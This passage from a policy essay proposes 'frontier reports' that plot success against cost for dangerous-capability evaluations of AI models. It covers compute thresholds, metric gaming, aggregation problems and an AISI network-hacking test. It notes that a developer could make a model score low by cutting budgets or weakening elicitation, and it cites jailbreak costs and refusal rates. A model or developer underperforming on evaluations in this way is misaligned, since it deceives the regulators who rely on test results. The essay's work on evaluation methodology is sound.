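where the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text comes to about 10²⁵ operations. At that level, as Tech Jack Solutions explains, the European Union's AI Act presumes a "systemic risk" and applies its strictest duties for such models. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets its line ten times higher, at 10²⁶. According to IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, a company counts as a "large frontier developer" under that law only if its annual revenue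 also exceeds $500 million. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore be a systemic risk in Brussels and below the line in Sacramento.

A compute threshold clearly affects decisions, because it determines which companies have legal duties, but it is less clear that it has misled anyone. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that a threshold should be clear, measurable, verifiable and correlated with risk, and that compute meets these criteria best, at least when lawmakers combine it with other measures. It also warns that without regular updates, a law may soon stop covering the systems it was meant for.

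The EU's threshold shows how quickly that can happen. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would soon pass it. Experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. A month later, Tech Jack Solutions reported second-hand that the research group Epoch AI already counted more than 30 models above the threshold.

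The threshold can also miss dangerous models, because better training methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. Training compute also leaves out the compute used to run a model, although using more compute at that stage can make the same model much more capable.

A frontier report couldn't replace the legal compute threshold, because the report exists only after testing. Regulators would do better to use the threshold to decide who has to test, then use the results to decide which protections to require. The AI Act leaves some room for this, because the Commission can also designate models below the threshold on other grounds, such as the number of users.

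### What happened when governments aimed at a score

The effects of making a number an official target are better documented outside AI. From 2003, the World Bank's *Doing Business* reports scored countries on measures such as the time needed to register a company or get a building permit. The Bank combined the scores into one ranking, which eventually covered 190 economies.

Governments openly aimed to climb the World Bank's Doing Business ranking. In 2012 President Putin ordered that Russia rise from 120th to 50th by 2015 and to 20th by 2018. India's government wanted a place in the top 50, and the country rose from 142nd to 63rd in five years. Some of the reforms behind such gains were useful, such as those that cut the number of steps needed to start a company. But the Bank collected its Indian data only in Delhi and Mumbai, so changes in two cities could lift the rank of a country of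 more than a billion people. In AI terms, the result had poor transferability, and readers could not tell this from the headline number.

The ranking also became worth manipulating. In 2021 the law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank had hired to investigate, found that staff had altered China's data for the 2018 edition under pressure from the Bank's leadership. The changes moved China from 85th place to 78th. Kristalina Georgieva, a senior Bank official at the time, disputed the findings about her own role. The Bank ended *Doing Business* that September. Its successor, *Business Ready*, has no overall ranking and gives separate scores for a country's regulations, its public services and how well both work in practice.

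In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a developer facing a threshold has the opposite incentive, because it would like its model to score low. It could do this without falsifying anything, by stopping the test at a small budget or putting little effort into elicitation. Readers could see the early stop if the report showed the whole curve of score against budget. Separate scores don't protect against bad data, though. The Bank's staff changed China's results on individual topics, and those results would have been just as wrong in a report with no ranking.

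## What are the strongest arguments against frontier reports?

The most obvious objection to frontier reports is that readers would lose a quick way to compare results. Investors lost something similar when the World Bank dropped its overall ranking, which had let them quickly tell whether India was a better place to invest than Russia.

### Frontiers stop ranking

Someone who has to decide which of 20 models to inspect first needs a ranking. A frontier report doesn't rank the models on the frontier, and each added measure tends to put more models there.

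Suppose 20 models get random scores that are independent across measures. To count the undominated ones on cost and success, line the models up from cheapest to most expensive. The fifth model is undominated only if it has the highest success rate of the first five, and the chance of that is 1/5. Adding up the chances for all 20 gives

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20 ≈ 3.6

With a third measure, the fifth model is undominated if none of the first five beats it on both of the other two. If Mₖ(i) is the expected number of undominated models among i models on k measures, then

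Mₖ₊₁(n) = Mₖ(1)/1 + Mₖ(2)/2 + … + Mₖ(n)/n

This follows from results in *Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples* (2009). The chance that one of two random models dominates the other is easier to calculate because it halves with each added measure.

| Measures | Undominated models, out of 20 | Chance that one of two models dominates the other |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 | 50% |
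| 3 | 7.3 | 25% |
| 4 | 11.0 | 12.5% |
| 9 | more than 19 | 0.4% |

*Pareto points in growing dimensions* (2026) proves that a large set of n points has almost no dominated points once the number of measures passes about 2 × log₂ n. For 20 models, that threshold is between eight and nine measures. Readers of a report with nine independent measures would therefore learn almost nothing about which model is better.

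Real scores aren't independent. The frontier is smaller if the good models are good at everything, but if a better score on one measure always means a worse score on the other, two measures are enough to put all 20 models on it. For cost and accuracy, the random count may not be far off. It puts 2.8 of nine models on the frontier, and *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, which tested nine, found just under a third on the frontier on average.

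The objection matters less for safety decisions, because the usual question is whether to release one model. In the first section's invented example, an official who worries about attackers with $100 can see that setup B succeeds 45% of the time for $50, and can decide whether that success rate is too high without ranking B against D. An official who does need to rank 20 models can sort them by the budget each needs to succeed half the time, which is one of the summary figures in METR's catalogue. The same curves can also be used to rank the models in other ways for other purposes.

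This argument limits how many measures a frontier report can use, but two or three are still workable. Testers can list everything else as conditions of each point.

### One good index might be enough

The best-known rival to a frontier is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale. It works much like the scoring of school exams that come in easy and hard versions. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

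score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_b × (C_m − D_b)))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty and a_b how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Epoch AI fits all these numbers at once, so a model gets an index value even if it has taken only some of the tests.

A single index loses little information when models have similar strengths and weaknesses, as they often do. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that benchmark performance is sometimes nearly one-dimensional, meaning that models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. A frontier across forty such benchmarks would be harder to read than the index and barely more informative.

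An index also lets researchers answer questions that they can't answer with a frontier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

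That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Even a good index therefore needs to be reported with its assumptions.

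The larger problem comes when the measures pull apart. Take three invented models scored on two skills, breaking into a network and staying undetected:

| | Breaks in | Stays undetected |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 |
| Q | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| R | 0 | 1 |

Suppose model P scores 1 at breaking in and 0 at staying undetected, R scores 0 and 1, and Q scores 0.45 on both. An index that gives breaking in a weight of w and staying undetected a weight of 1 − w scores P at w, R at 1 − w and Q at 0.45. Q can't rank first under any weights, because either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, and with equal weights it ranks last. Yet Q is the only one of the three that can break in undetected, and it would do so about 20% of the time if the two skills are independent (0.45 × 0.45).

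A plain Pareto frontier keeps Q, because neither P nor R dominates it. The stricter frontier used in product benchmarks, which also counts mixtures, would drop Q. Someone who tosses a coin to choose between P and R averages 0.5 on each skill, which beats Q's scores. But that person never gets in unseen, because the attack needs both skills at once. An index that multiplied the two scores would rank Q first, but its designer would have to know in advance that the attack needs both skills.

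Rules that avoid weights altogether have their own trouble. Gordienko and colleagues treat each measure as a voter and look at MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. In formal logic, three models came out in these orders:

| | Accuracy | Speed | Shortness of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Middle | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Worst | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

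GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two, so ranking the models by majority produces a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues searched over sets of three measures and found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

Averaging each model's ranks always gives an order, but adding one model can change the order of the others. In high-school world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked third and GPT-3.5 fifth among 15 models. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all of them, moved GPT-3.5 up to fourth and Claude 3 Opus down to fifth. Adding a single model could reverse the order of two others in this way in 44 of the 57 subjects.

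The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that some such defect is unavoidable. With three or more models and at least two measures, no rule can turn every possible set of rankings into one consistent order while meeting three conditions:

- If every measure ranks one model above another, the overall order does too.
- No single measure always decides the result.
- The order of two models depends only on how each measure ranks those two.

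The theorem has two relevant limits. It covers only rules that use rankings alone, so it doesn't apply to a weighted sum of actual scores on fixed scales, though someone then has to choose the weights. It also requires the rule to work for every possible pattern of rankings, and real patterns may be more regular. Suppose the smallest model is best on speed, the largest on accuracy and one in between on value for money, and on each measure scores fall steadily as models get further in size from the best one. Majority voting then gives a consistent order. Gordienko and colleagues found this structure in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and measures, while the rest lacked it in at least one subject.

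Arrow's first condition is close to dominance. A frontier ranks one result above another only when all the measures agree, and leaves other pairs unranked. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies to methods that produce a full order.

A single index is better than a frontier report for tracking general ability across many similar tests, but it hides the choice the reader has to make when there is a tradeoff between success and cost, or between protection and wrongful refusals. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) reviewed 56 sources on ways to measure AI progress and found no single number that could replace the rest. One of its examples is an evaluation by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, which reported a combined capability score with the token budgets and the cost of the runs. An index like that could be one axis of a frontier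 report.

### Lucky runs get onto the frontier

Suppose a tester tries ten setups 20 times each, and each setup has a true success rate of 50%. The highest observed success rate among the ten will average about 67%, for the same reason that a naive oracle overrates the models it picks.

Plotting the results against cost makes this worse. Suppose the ten setups cost $10, $20 and so on up to $100. A setup gets onto the frontier only by beating every cheaper one, so the line can only climb. It will start at around 50% and typically end near 67%, after two or three steps. A reader would conclude that spending more helps, even though it makes no difference in this example.

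Luck can also hide a danger. If one setup truly succeeds 60% of the time and a cheaper one 50%, then after 20 tries each, the better setup will score no higher than the other about three times in ten. It then drops off the frontier, and a report that shows only the frontier omits it.

Rerunning the winning setup fixes most of this. Twenty new attempts will average 50%, however lucky the first twenty were, and they add only 10% to the original 200 attempts. The margin of error is still about 22 points either way, so a tester who wants a more precise figure should make a hundred new attempts, which cuts the margin to about 10. Testing all ten setups 200 times each would also help, since the best would score only about 55%, but that takes far more runs.

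The tester should also publish the dominated setups, with the number of attempts at each. Then a reader can see that 11 successes out of 20 and 9 out of 20 are much the same result.

Headline numbers are also subject to selection bias, and usually nobody can check for it. If a developer tries ten prompts and reports only the best result, readers can't tell from the percentage that there were nine others. Yu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks typically report a single estimate with no confidence interval. A frontier report at least shows that several results were compared. Selection bias is a reason to budget for repeat runs, and a report without them should leave out the frontier and print the raw table.

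### Whoever picks the axes can pick the picture

A model is on the frontier if it is best on any one measure. A developer whose model loses on both cost and success can add measures, such as response time, output tokens, or some kind of reliability, until the model comes first on one, and then truthfully announce a place on the Pareto frontier. Mistral's chart of active parameters, described earlier, made its model look better through a similar choice of measure.

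Leaving out an axis, such as severity of harm, can mislead just as much. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 36 distinguish between levels of harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for how they set the levels. A frontier built from the other 174 would count a rude joke and instructions for a nerve agent as one failure each.

Outsiders can correct a flattering chart by drawing their own only if they have the data. Costa assembled public records for 62 AI systems and found both a training compute estimate and a METR time horizon for only seven. Nineteen of the 27 closed systems had no compute estimate, including every closed release from 2026 in his sample, and none of the 35 open-weight systems had a time horizon. Of the 71 main measurements in his records, 52 came from a single METR programme. Costa chose the systems for a particular analysis, so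 these shares describe his sample, not the whole field. Even so, outsiders would have almost no data for plotting capability against training compute for 2026's closed models.

The best answer to this argument is that a single number gives its author even more freedom. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version of the same report was just below two, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement may have been accurate, but an author who makes only one claim can choose whether to present an uncertain figure as above or below a round number.

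A frontier report can limit this freedom if someone other than the developer fixes the axes before the test and keeps them the same from one release to the next. But developers learn to do well on whatever testers always measure, a problem Yu and colleagues raise about fixed metrics in general. One compromise would let testers add an axis at any time but require them to disclose when they drop one.

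A developer that reports voluntarily and chooses its own axes can't offer this assurance, even if it is honest. The argument therefore defeats a developer's boast that its own model is "on the Pareto frontier", but not a report whose axes came from a regulator or an outside evaluator.

### Sweeps multiply the cost of testing

Testing every combination of four budgets, three scaffolds, two levels of realism, and safeguards on or off would require 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 settings. If a headline number takes 20 runs in one setting, the full grid takes 960 at the same number of runs per setting.

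Testers can avoid much of this. All four budgets can come from the same long runs, as McFadyen and colleagues showed, so only 12 settings need separate runs. If testers also start from one baseline and change one thing at a time, they need only five settings: the baseline, two other scaffolds, the other level of realism and the other safeguard setting. On AISI's hacking puzzles, where a full set of runs at a large budget costs roughly $3,550, five settings would cost about $18,000 and twelve about $43,000. Either sum would be minor for a leading AI company but significant for a university group.

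Changing one thing at a time can miss effects that appear only in combination. A scaffold might help only when the safeguards are on, for instance because it splits a suspicious request into innocent parts. Testers who suspect such an interaction have to test that combination as well.

Evaluators can also save money by first testing the model with its safeguards off, the largest budget and the best available tools. If it fails, weaker settings are unlikely to show more, and a sweep would add little. A sweep is worth the money once the model succeeds, because readers then need to know how small a budget is enough. This approach depends on having found good tools for the first test, which nobody can guarantee.

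Costa mentions adaptive testing as another way to reduce testing effort. The results so far determine which task comes next, as in some computerised exams, so the tester wastes fewer runs on tasks that are far too easy or too hard. He also warns that rankings from such methods can be unstable when the sample of models is small or clustered.

Staff time is harder to save. METR already needs one to two weeks to measure each model's time horizon, and an institute that spends a month testing one danger thoroughly may not have time to test another. I expect most institutes to reserve sweeps for the few dangers that come closest to a threshold.

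The cost argument does hold for tests with human participants. A second budget level or a second kind of participant might have doubled the $1.9 million cost of the biology laboratory trial, which was already too small for its single comparison. Such a trial should put all its participants into one well-chosen comparison, and its report should describe the conditions in words.

### The cheapest attack is what an attacker wants to know

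A frontier report has to give the conditions of each point, and in a dangerous-capability evaluation those conditions can come close to instructions. In the first section's example, someone discovered a setup, E, that broke in 70% of the time for $40. Defenders need to know that E exists, but a thorough report would also list the tools and prompts it used, which attackers would like to know.

Developers already hold back evidence, partly for this reason. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's safety information could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The company's answer is to give outside evaluators deep access and have them publish what they can.

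How much outside reviewers can publish has varied a lot. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and read five passages that the public version left out. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four developers, the companies withheld nothing important to the conclusions beyond what was disclosed in the text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October under an agreement that let Anthropic veto or redact it. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the three METR researchers had seen only the company's internal report.

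The November 5 assessment went much deeper, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

The missing evidence was relevant to deciding whether Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from these models was low. But METR, which had seen the private version and much other data, thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

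Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public report centres on the capabilities index and similar estimates, while METR relied most on information that it couldn't show. This should worry supporters of frontier reports, because secrecy pushes evaluators back towards headline numbers. Evaluators can publish an index even when they have to withhold the detailed evidence, since nobody can reconstruct a training method from an index.

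However, Anthropic described the November redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which has little to do with attackers. The redactions are weak evidence that a chart of attack costs would help criminals, though they are good evidence that developers withhold information. Most of what a frontier report needs, such as the price of a run, the number of attempts and whether the safeguards were on, reveals little about how the model was trained.

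Where the danger does come from attackers, testers can often publish the result without the method. Someone who reads that it took $58 to find a jailbreak of Grok 4.5 still doesn't know which jailbreak works. Attackers could use the figure to pick a weak model, but someone who started searching at random would find a working attack for about the same $58. Testers can also give the developer time to fix a problem before they publish, as security researchers usually do with software flaws.

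In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not only their verdicts. Companies mostly learn about each other's safety work from public documents, because sharing it privately with a competitor is legally and socially awkward. Publication also brings in outside scientists, who stand to gain much less than the companies do from going fast. And it lets others judge the evaluators, so a company can't simply hire a friendly one.

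Cotra works with METR, so she is partly arguing for the way METR would like to operate. Her argument also conflicts with Anthropic's stated reason for redacting, since a detail that helps a competitor copy a safety practice may also help it build stronger models. Cotra accepts that redactions will limit what evaluators can publish. Her example is METR's investigation of a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR described its methods but left out its prompts and code, and Cotra thinks a careful reader can still interpret the findings about as well as she can.

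This compromise isn't enough for the most dangerous capabilities. If a tester finds a cheap way to get a model to help with a biological weapon, even a vague description of the tools might save an attacker months. In such cases, the argument against publishing the full report succeeds. Government officials and vetted evaluators could still read it, and the public would get a less detailed version, perhaps with costs rounded to the nearest factor of ten.

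Readers of the rougher version need to know what is missing. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR had the right to disclose that the company had made redactions and whether any findings depended heavily on them. Its November assessment includes a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A public frontier report could do the same for each point, so readers can tell which results they have to take on trust.

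## What would a frontier report of a dangerous-capability evaluation contain?

To answer the objections above, a frontier report should use two or three measures, include repeat runs and list everything else as conditions. AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, the simulated company network, is a good case for trying this format. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network, according to Constantin. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

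The table divides a report into eight parts. The middle column gives the main published results for GPT-6.2 Astra, and the last column lists what a reader would still need.

| Part of the report | Zero Energy result | Still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Threat and attacker | Taking over a hardened company network without human help | Which attacker the test represents |
| Budget | About $50 for the fastest run, $168 for the median | The spending limit and the cost of the most expensive run |
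| Trials | 12 runs of a pre-release version, 10 to 13 November | Runs on a second network |
| Success | 12 out of 12 | Success at each level of spending |
| Still rising? | No, success reached 100% | A harder test |
| Differences from a real attack | Safeguards off, no active defenders, extra starting access because of a setup error | Runs with safeguards, with defenders and with the error fixed |
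| Evidence of transfer | Security experts reviewed the design | A comparison with live networks or real attacks |
| Summary for a decision | AISI says the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating | A threshold with numbers in it |

### Choosing the attacker and the budgets

A tester should begin by specifying the attacker, because the rest of the test depends on who it is. A criminal gang that pays for ordinary access to the model faces OpenAI's safeguards and might spend a few hundred dollars per target. A foreign intelligence service that has stolen a copy of the model could remove the safeguards and spend millions. AISI's test had no safeguards, which matches the intelligence service's situation, but the median cost of $168 is well within the gang's budget.

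Another possible attacker waits for a model that anyone can download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best downloadable models in mid-2026 were about as good at hacking as the leading closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. If that gap holds, a downloadable model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra would appear between about March and June 2027, and users could remove its safeguards. AISI warns that its finding doesn't predict whether downloadable models will match the most recent jumps in ability. But a test without safeguards is the right one for this attacker, and the main uncertainty is when such a model will appear.

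Once testers have named the attacker, they can choose budgets ranging from below what the poorest plausible attacker would pay to above what the richest would. Raising the budget by a constant factor, as in $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000, covers a wide range with few points. Testers should fix the budgets before the first run so that nobody can pick the most convenient one afterwards.

The report should give each budget in both tokens and dollars. A 100M-token run on The Last Ones, AISI's earlier simulated network, cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model didn't get as far, but a chart in tokens alone wouldn't show that its run was about 70 times cheaper than the Opus run. The report should also give the hours each run took, since defenders have longer to notice a slow attack.

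### From twelve runs to a curve

Readers can reconstruct part of the curve of success against spending from the published figures. All 12 runs succeeded, at a median cost of $168, so half had succeeded by the time spending reached $168 per run. At least one had succeeded by about $50, the cost of the fastest run.

| Spending per run | Runs that had succeeded | 95% range for the true success rate |
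|---|---|---|
| $50 | At least 1 of 12 | Above 0.2% |
| $168 | 6 of 12 | 21% to 79% |
| Cost of the most expensive run | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The ranges are wide because 12 runs is a small sample. Even success in all 12 is compatible with a model that fails a quarter of the time. Publishing the cost of every run would let readers plot the rest of the curve without new tests.

The full curve would also correct the impression left by the headline on Constantin's article, that the model beat the test "in five hours". That was the fastest of the 12 runs, at 5 hours 18 minutes. The median was 15.4 hours, and the difference could matter to a company whose security staff check for intrusions every morning.

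The older GPT-6 Astra solved the network in all 11 of the runs that finished, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per run. The newer model therefore needed about 61% less money and 64% less time. A report should also give the number of runs that didn't finish and the reasons. Testers can reasonably leave out a run that stopped because a server crashed, but a run that stopped because the model gave up should count as a failure in the success rate.

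AISI has already published charts for The Last Ones that plot a model's average progress against the tokens it used. A shaded area around each line spans the worst to the best of ten runs. It shows how much the runs varied, but it can only widen as testers add more runs. To judge how far to trust the average, readers need a confidence band, which usually narrows with more runs.

GPT-6.2 Astra's curve on Zero Energy has reached 100%, so success there can no longer distinguish it from a stronger model. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". Testers can still compare the two models that solved it by cost and time, which is another reason to record those measures.

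At the other extreme, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, and a score of 0% doesn't show how close it came. AISI gave more detail on The Last Ones, reporting that Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. A frontier report on Sol would also give the average number of steps it completed and state whether it was still advancing when its budget ran out.

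Testers can use a few short runs to decide where to use more compute. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* found that statistical fits to 20 runs, cut off at 1M tokens, could distinguish one generation of models from the next. The full evaluation took five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50M tokens per run. But new models also solve new tasks that are hard to predict from old results, so short runs can't replace long ones.

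### Listing the differences from a real attack

For each difference between the test and a real attack, the report should state whether it probably makes the attack look easier or harder. Three differences in AISI's test make the attack look easier than it would be for an ordinary customer: AISI had turned the safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and the setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But Zero Energy follows many of the recommended security practices, which makes the attack look harder than it may be against a company that neglects them. AISI also used only one network, so the test can't show whether another would be easier or harder to attack.

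Some of these gaps would be cheap to close. Twelve new runs with the setup error fixed would cost about $2,000 in model usage at the median price, very little compared with five months of building, though staff would have to supervise the runs. Adding defenders would cost more, because people or software would have to watch the network and respond during every run.

Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest that the absence of defenders matters. Astra outscored the older GPT-5.6 Sol on short challenges that simulate network attacks (averaging 100% to Sol's 94%) and on finding and exploiting software flaws (100% to 85%), but the two scored about the same on evading detection (52% and 51%). These are separate exercises, and a real security team might miss a clumsy intruder or catch a careful one, so multiplying the 100% by the 52% would not give the share of attacks that would go unnoticed.

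Irregular also found that Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets", yet it beat AISI's hardened network in every completed run. The word "hardened" evidently covers a wide range of defences. A report should therefore list the protections in place, such as how the network limited each account's access and whether software monitored the network for intrusions.

The evidence for transferability needs only a sentence or two. For Zero Energy, a fair entry might read, "Security experts reviewed the network's design. The results have not yet been compared with a live company network or with known attacks." In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) suggests asking what an evaluation measured and what claims that supports. AISI measured whether models could take over one particular network. This supports the claim that they can find a way in that nobody planted, but not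 a claim about how often they would succeed against banks.

### One line for a decision

Most readers will see only one line, so the testers should write it themselves and connect it to a decision. For an official deciding whether OpenAI may offer the model without safeguards, it might read:

*With its safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened but undefended test network in 12 of 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. Keep the safeguards on until testers have tried it against active defenders.*

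The line contains a headline number and the conditions most likely to change its meaning. It uses the median cost because reporting the fastest run would exaggerate the danger.

Other decisions need less evidence. The NCSC responded to the result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now. A company deciding whether to fix known weaknesses doesn't need to know whether the true success rate against defenders is 30% or 80%, since the repairs are worthwhile either way. The official deciding on the safeguards might well choose differently at 3% than at 80%, so has a reason to wait for the further test.

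### A threshold with more than one number

A model meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. The definition doesn't specify a budget or a success rate, so two experts could agree on every result and still disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

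A threshold could instead be a region on the chart. One illustration, which no government or company has adopted, is "at least 50% success for under $1,000 against active defenders". If S(x) is the share of runs that succeed for x dollars or less against active defenders, a model has entered the region when

S($1,000) ≥ 50%

The tester needs to check only this one point, because a cumulative curve never falls.

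The true success rate is uncertain, so the check can be inconclusive. Out of 20 runs, 15 or more successes would show with 95% confidence that the model is in the region, and 5 or fewer would show that it isn't. Anything from 6 to 14 would be inconclusive. With 100 runs, the inconclusive range would narrow from 30–70% of runs to 40–60%. Each run costs at most $1,000, so the larger test would cost up to $100,000 in model usage.

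Zero Energy had no active defenders, so it is unknown whether GPT-6.2 Astra meets this threshold. If the threshold covered undefended networks instead, the model would need to succeed for under $1,000 in at least 10 of AISI's 12 runs. All 12 runs succeeded, at a median cost of $168, so at least 10 very likely cost less than $1,000, but confirming this would require the full list of costs.

Regulators should decide in advance what an undecided result means. When OpenAI first described Astra's hacking ability, it said it could not rule out the Critical level and began planning its response before it had a definite answer. Planning for the danger while the result is undecided is a sensible default for severe dangers, and it gives the developer a reason to pay for more runs. If undecided results counted as safe, a developer could pass by testing too little.

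A single region can still miss some dangerous attacks. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into any one company, at $10 per attempt. An attacker could try 1,000 companies for $10,000 and expect to get into about 50 of them, even though the model's success rate is far below 50%. A second region, such as "at least 5% success for under $20", would cover this case. A model would then cross the threshold by entering either region.

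To choose the edges well, regulators need an estimate of the harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) divides the risk from an attack into four factors, which in the simplest case multiply:

expected harm = number of attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

The paper first estimates these factors for a world with little or no use of AI, then uses scores on two hacking benchmarks as evidence of how much AI would raise them. A frontier report is most useful for estimating the third factor. Its cost figures also help with the first two, because more people can afford a cheaper attack and they can repeat it more often. Estimates of the harm from each success have to come from other sources, such as records of past attacks.

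### When the test needs people

In biology, where tests need people in a laboratory, the important budget is materials and weeks of practice, not tokens. A report may contain only one comparison, between people who had a model and people who did not.

That comparison needs to be much larger than the 2025 laboratory trial, in which 6.6% of the novices without models and 5.2% of those with them completed the core tasks. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, by the standard formula, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. Its total of 640 would be roughly four times the number in the 2025 trial. If the cost rose in proportion, it would go from $1.9 million to about $8 million.

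Reporting each stage separately would help, because more people succeed at the early stages, so differences there are easier to detect. Even so, confirming the gap the trial found in success at growing human cells (68.8% against 55.3%) would take about 200 people per group.

A threshold for biology could be a ratio, such as "doubles a novice's chance of success on a typical laboratory task". Under the three-outcome rule, the laboratory trial's result is undecided, because its 95% range (0.74 to 2.62) includes 2. Summarising it as "no significant effect" would omit the possibility that models double a novice's chance of success.

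Between trials, testers would still rely on questions answered on a screen, and the report should describe exactly what those questions test. Batalis points out that spotting errors that testers added to a published laboratory protocol is different from helping someone work out why an experiment failed. The two skills may overlap, but a high score on the first is not direct evidence of the second.

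The results of a biology trial go out of date as stronger models are released, so the report should also name the models that participants used and list any stronger ones released since. A regulator can then see that a trial of 2025 models provides little evidence of what a novice could do with a 2026 model.

### How close does existing reporting come?

AISI's comparison of downloadable and closed models is already close to a frontier report. AISI plots progress against tokens, shows the spread over ten runs, gives the dollar cost and states that the simulated networks had no defenders. It also warns that its setup probably underestimated the downloadable models slightly, and that the curves can't show whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. The report would mainly need to add confidence bands, a named attacker and a decision.

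As a general policy, AISI now tests leading models at several budgets and reports their reach and reliability at each, so that readers can tell a weak model from one whose budget was too small. It is also sharing the method with partners abroad.

Government evaluation bodies have begun to write common guidance through the Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. NAAIMES (2026), a guide for outside evaluators, covers the steps of an evaluation in order, from choosing objectives to designing the protocol and drawing out the model's capabilities. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department as part of the network's work, asks evaluators to disclose enough for others to understand, trust and responsibly use the results. Both documents would help with a frontier report, but an evaluator still has to decide how many budgets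 to test and which measures to plot.

OpenAI's guidance on third-party evaluations is more specific, and the evidence it asks for depends on the claim. To show what a system can do, an evaluator should use the strongest setup that a capable user would reasonably use, report the tools, budget, tokens, cost and time, and explain why the setup is a credible stand-in for real use. To show that one system outperforms another, the evaluator should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same for both. A frontier report states these conditions for each point, but an evaluator could follow the guidance and publish only one point.

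Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) uses "safety eval" to mean a measure of a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm, and explicitly excludes tests of specific capabilities. Its advice therefore applies to what this report calls alignment and safeguard evaluations. It does not apply to Zero Energy, because AISI was testing the models' ability to break in, not their tendency to do so.

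Developers' announcements still rely on single figures. In its account of preparing Astra for release, OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests that got through fell by about four fifths. A frontier report would also need the number of tries per request, the cost of a successful jailbreak and the share of harmless requests refused. It would need separate results for accounts OpenAI considers higher risk, since the model refuses more of their requests.

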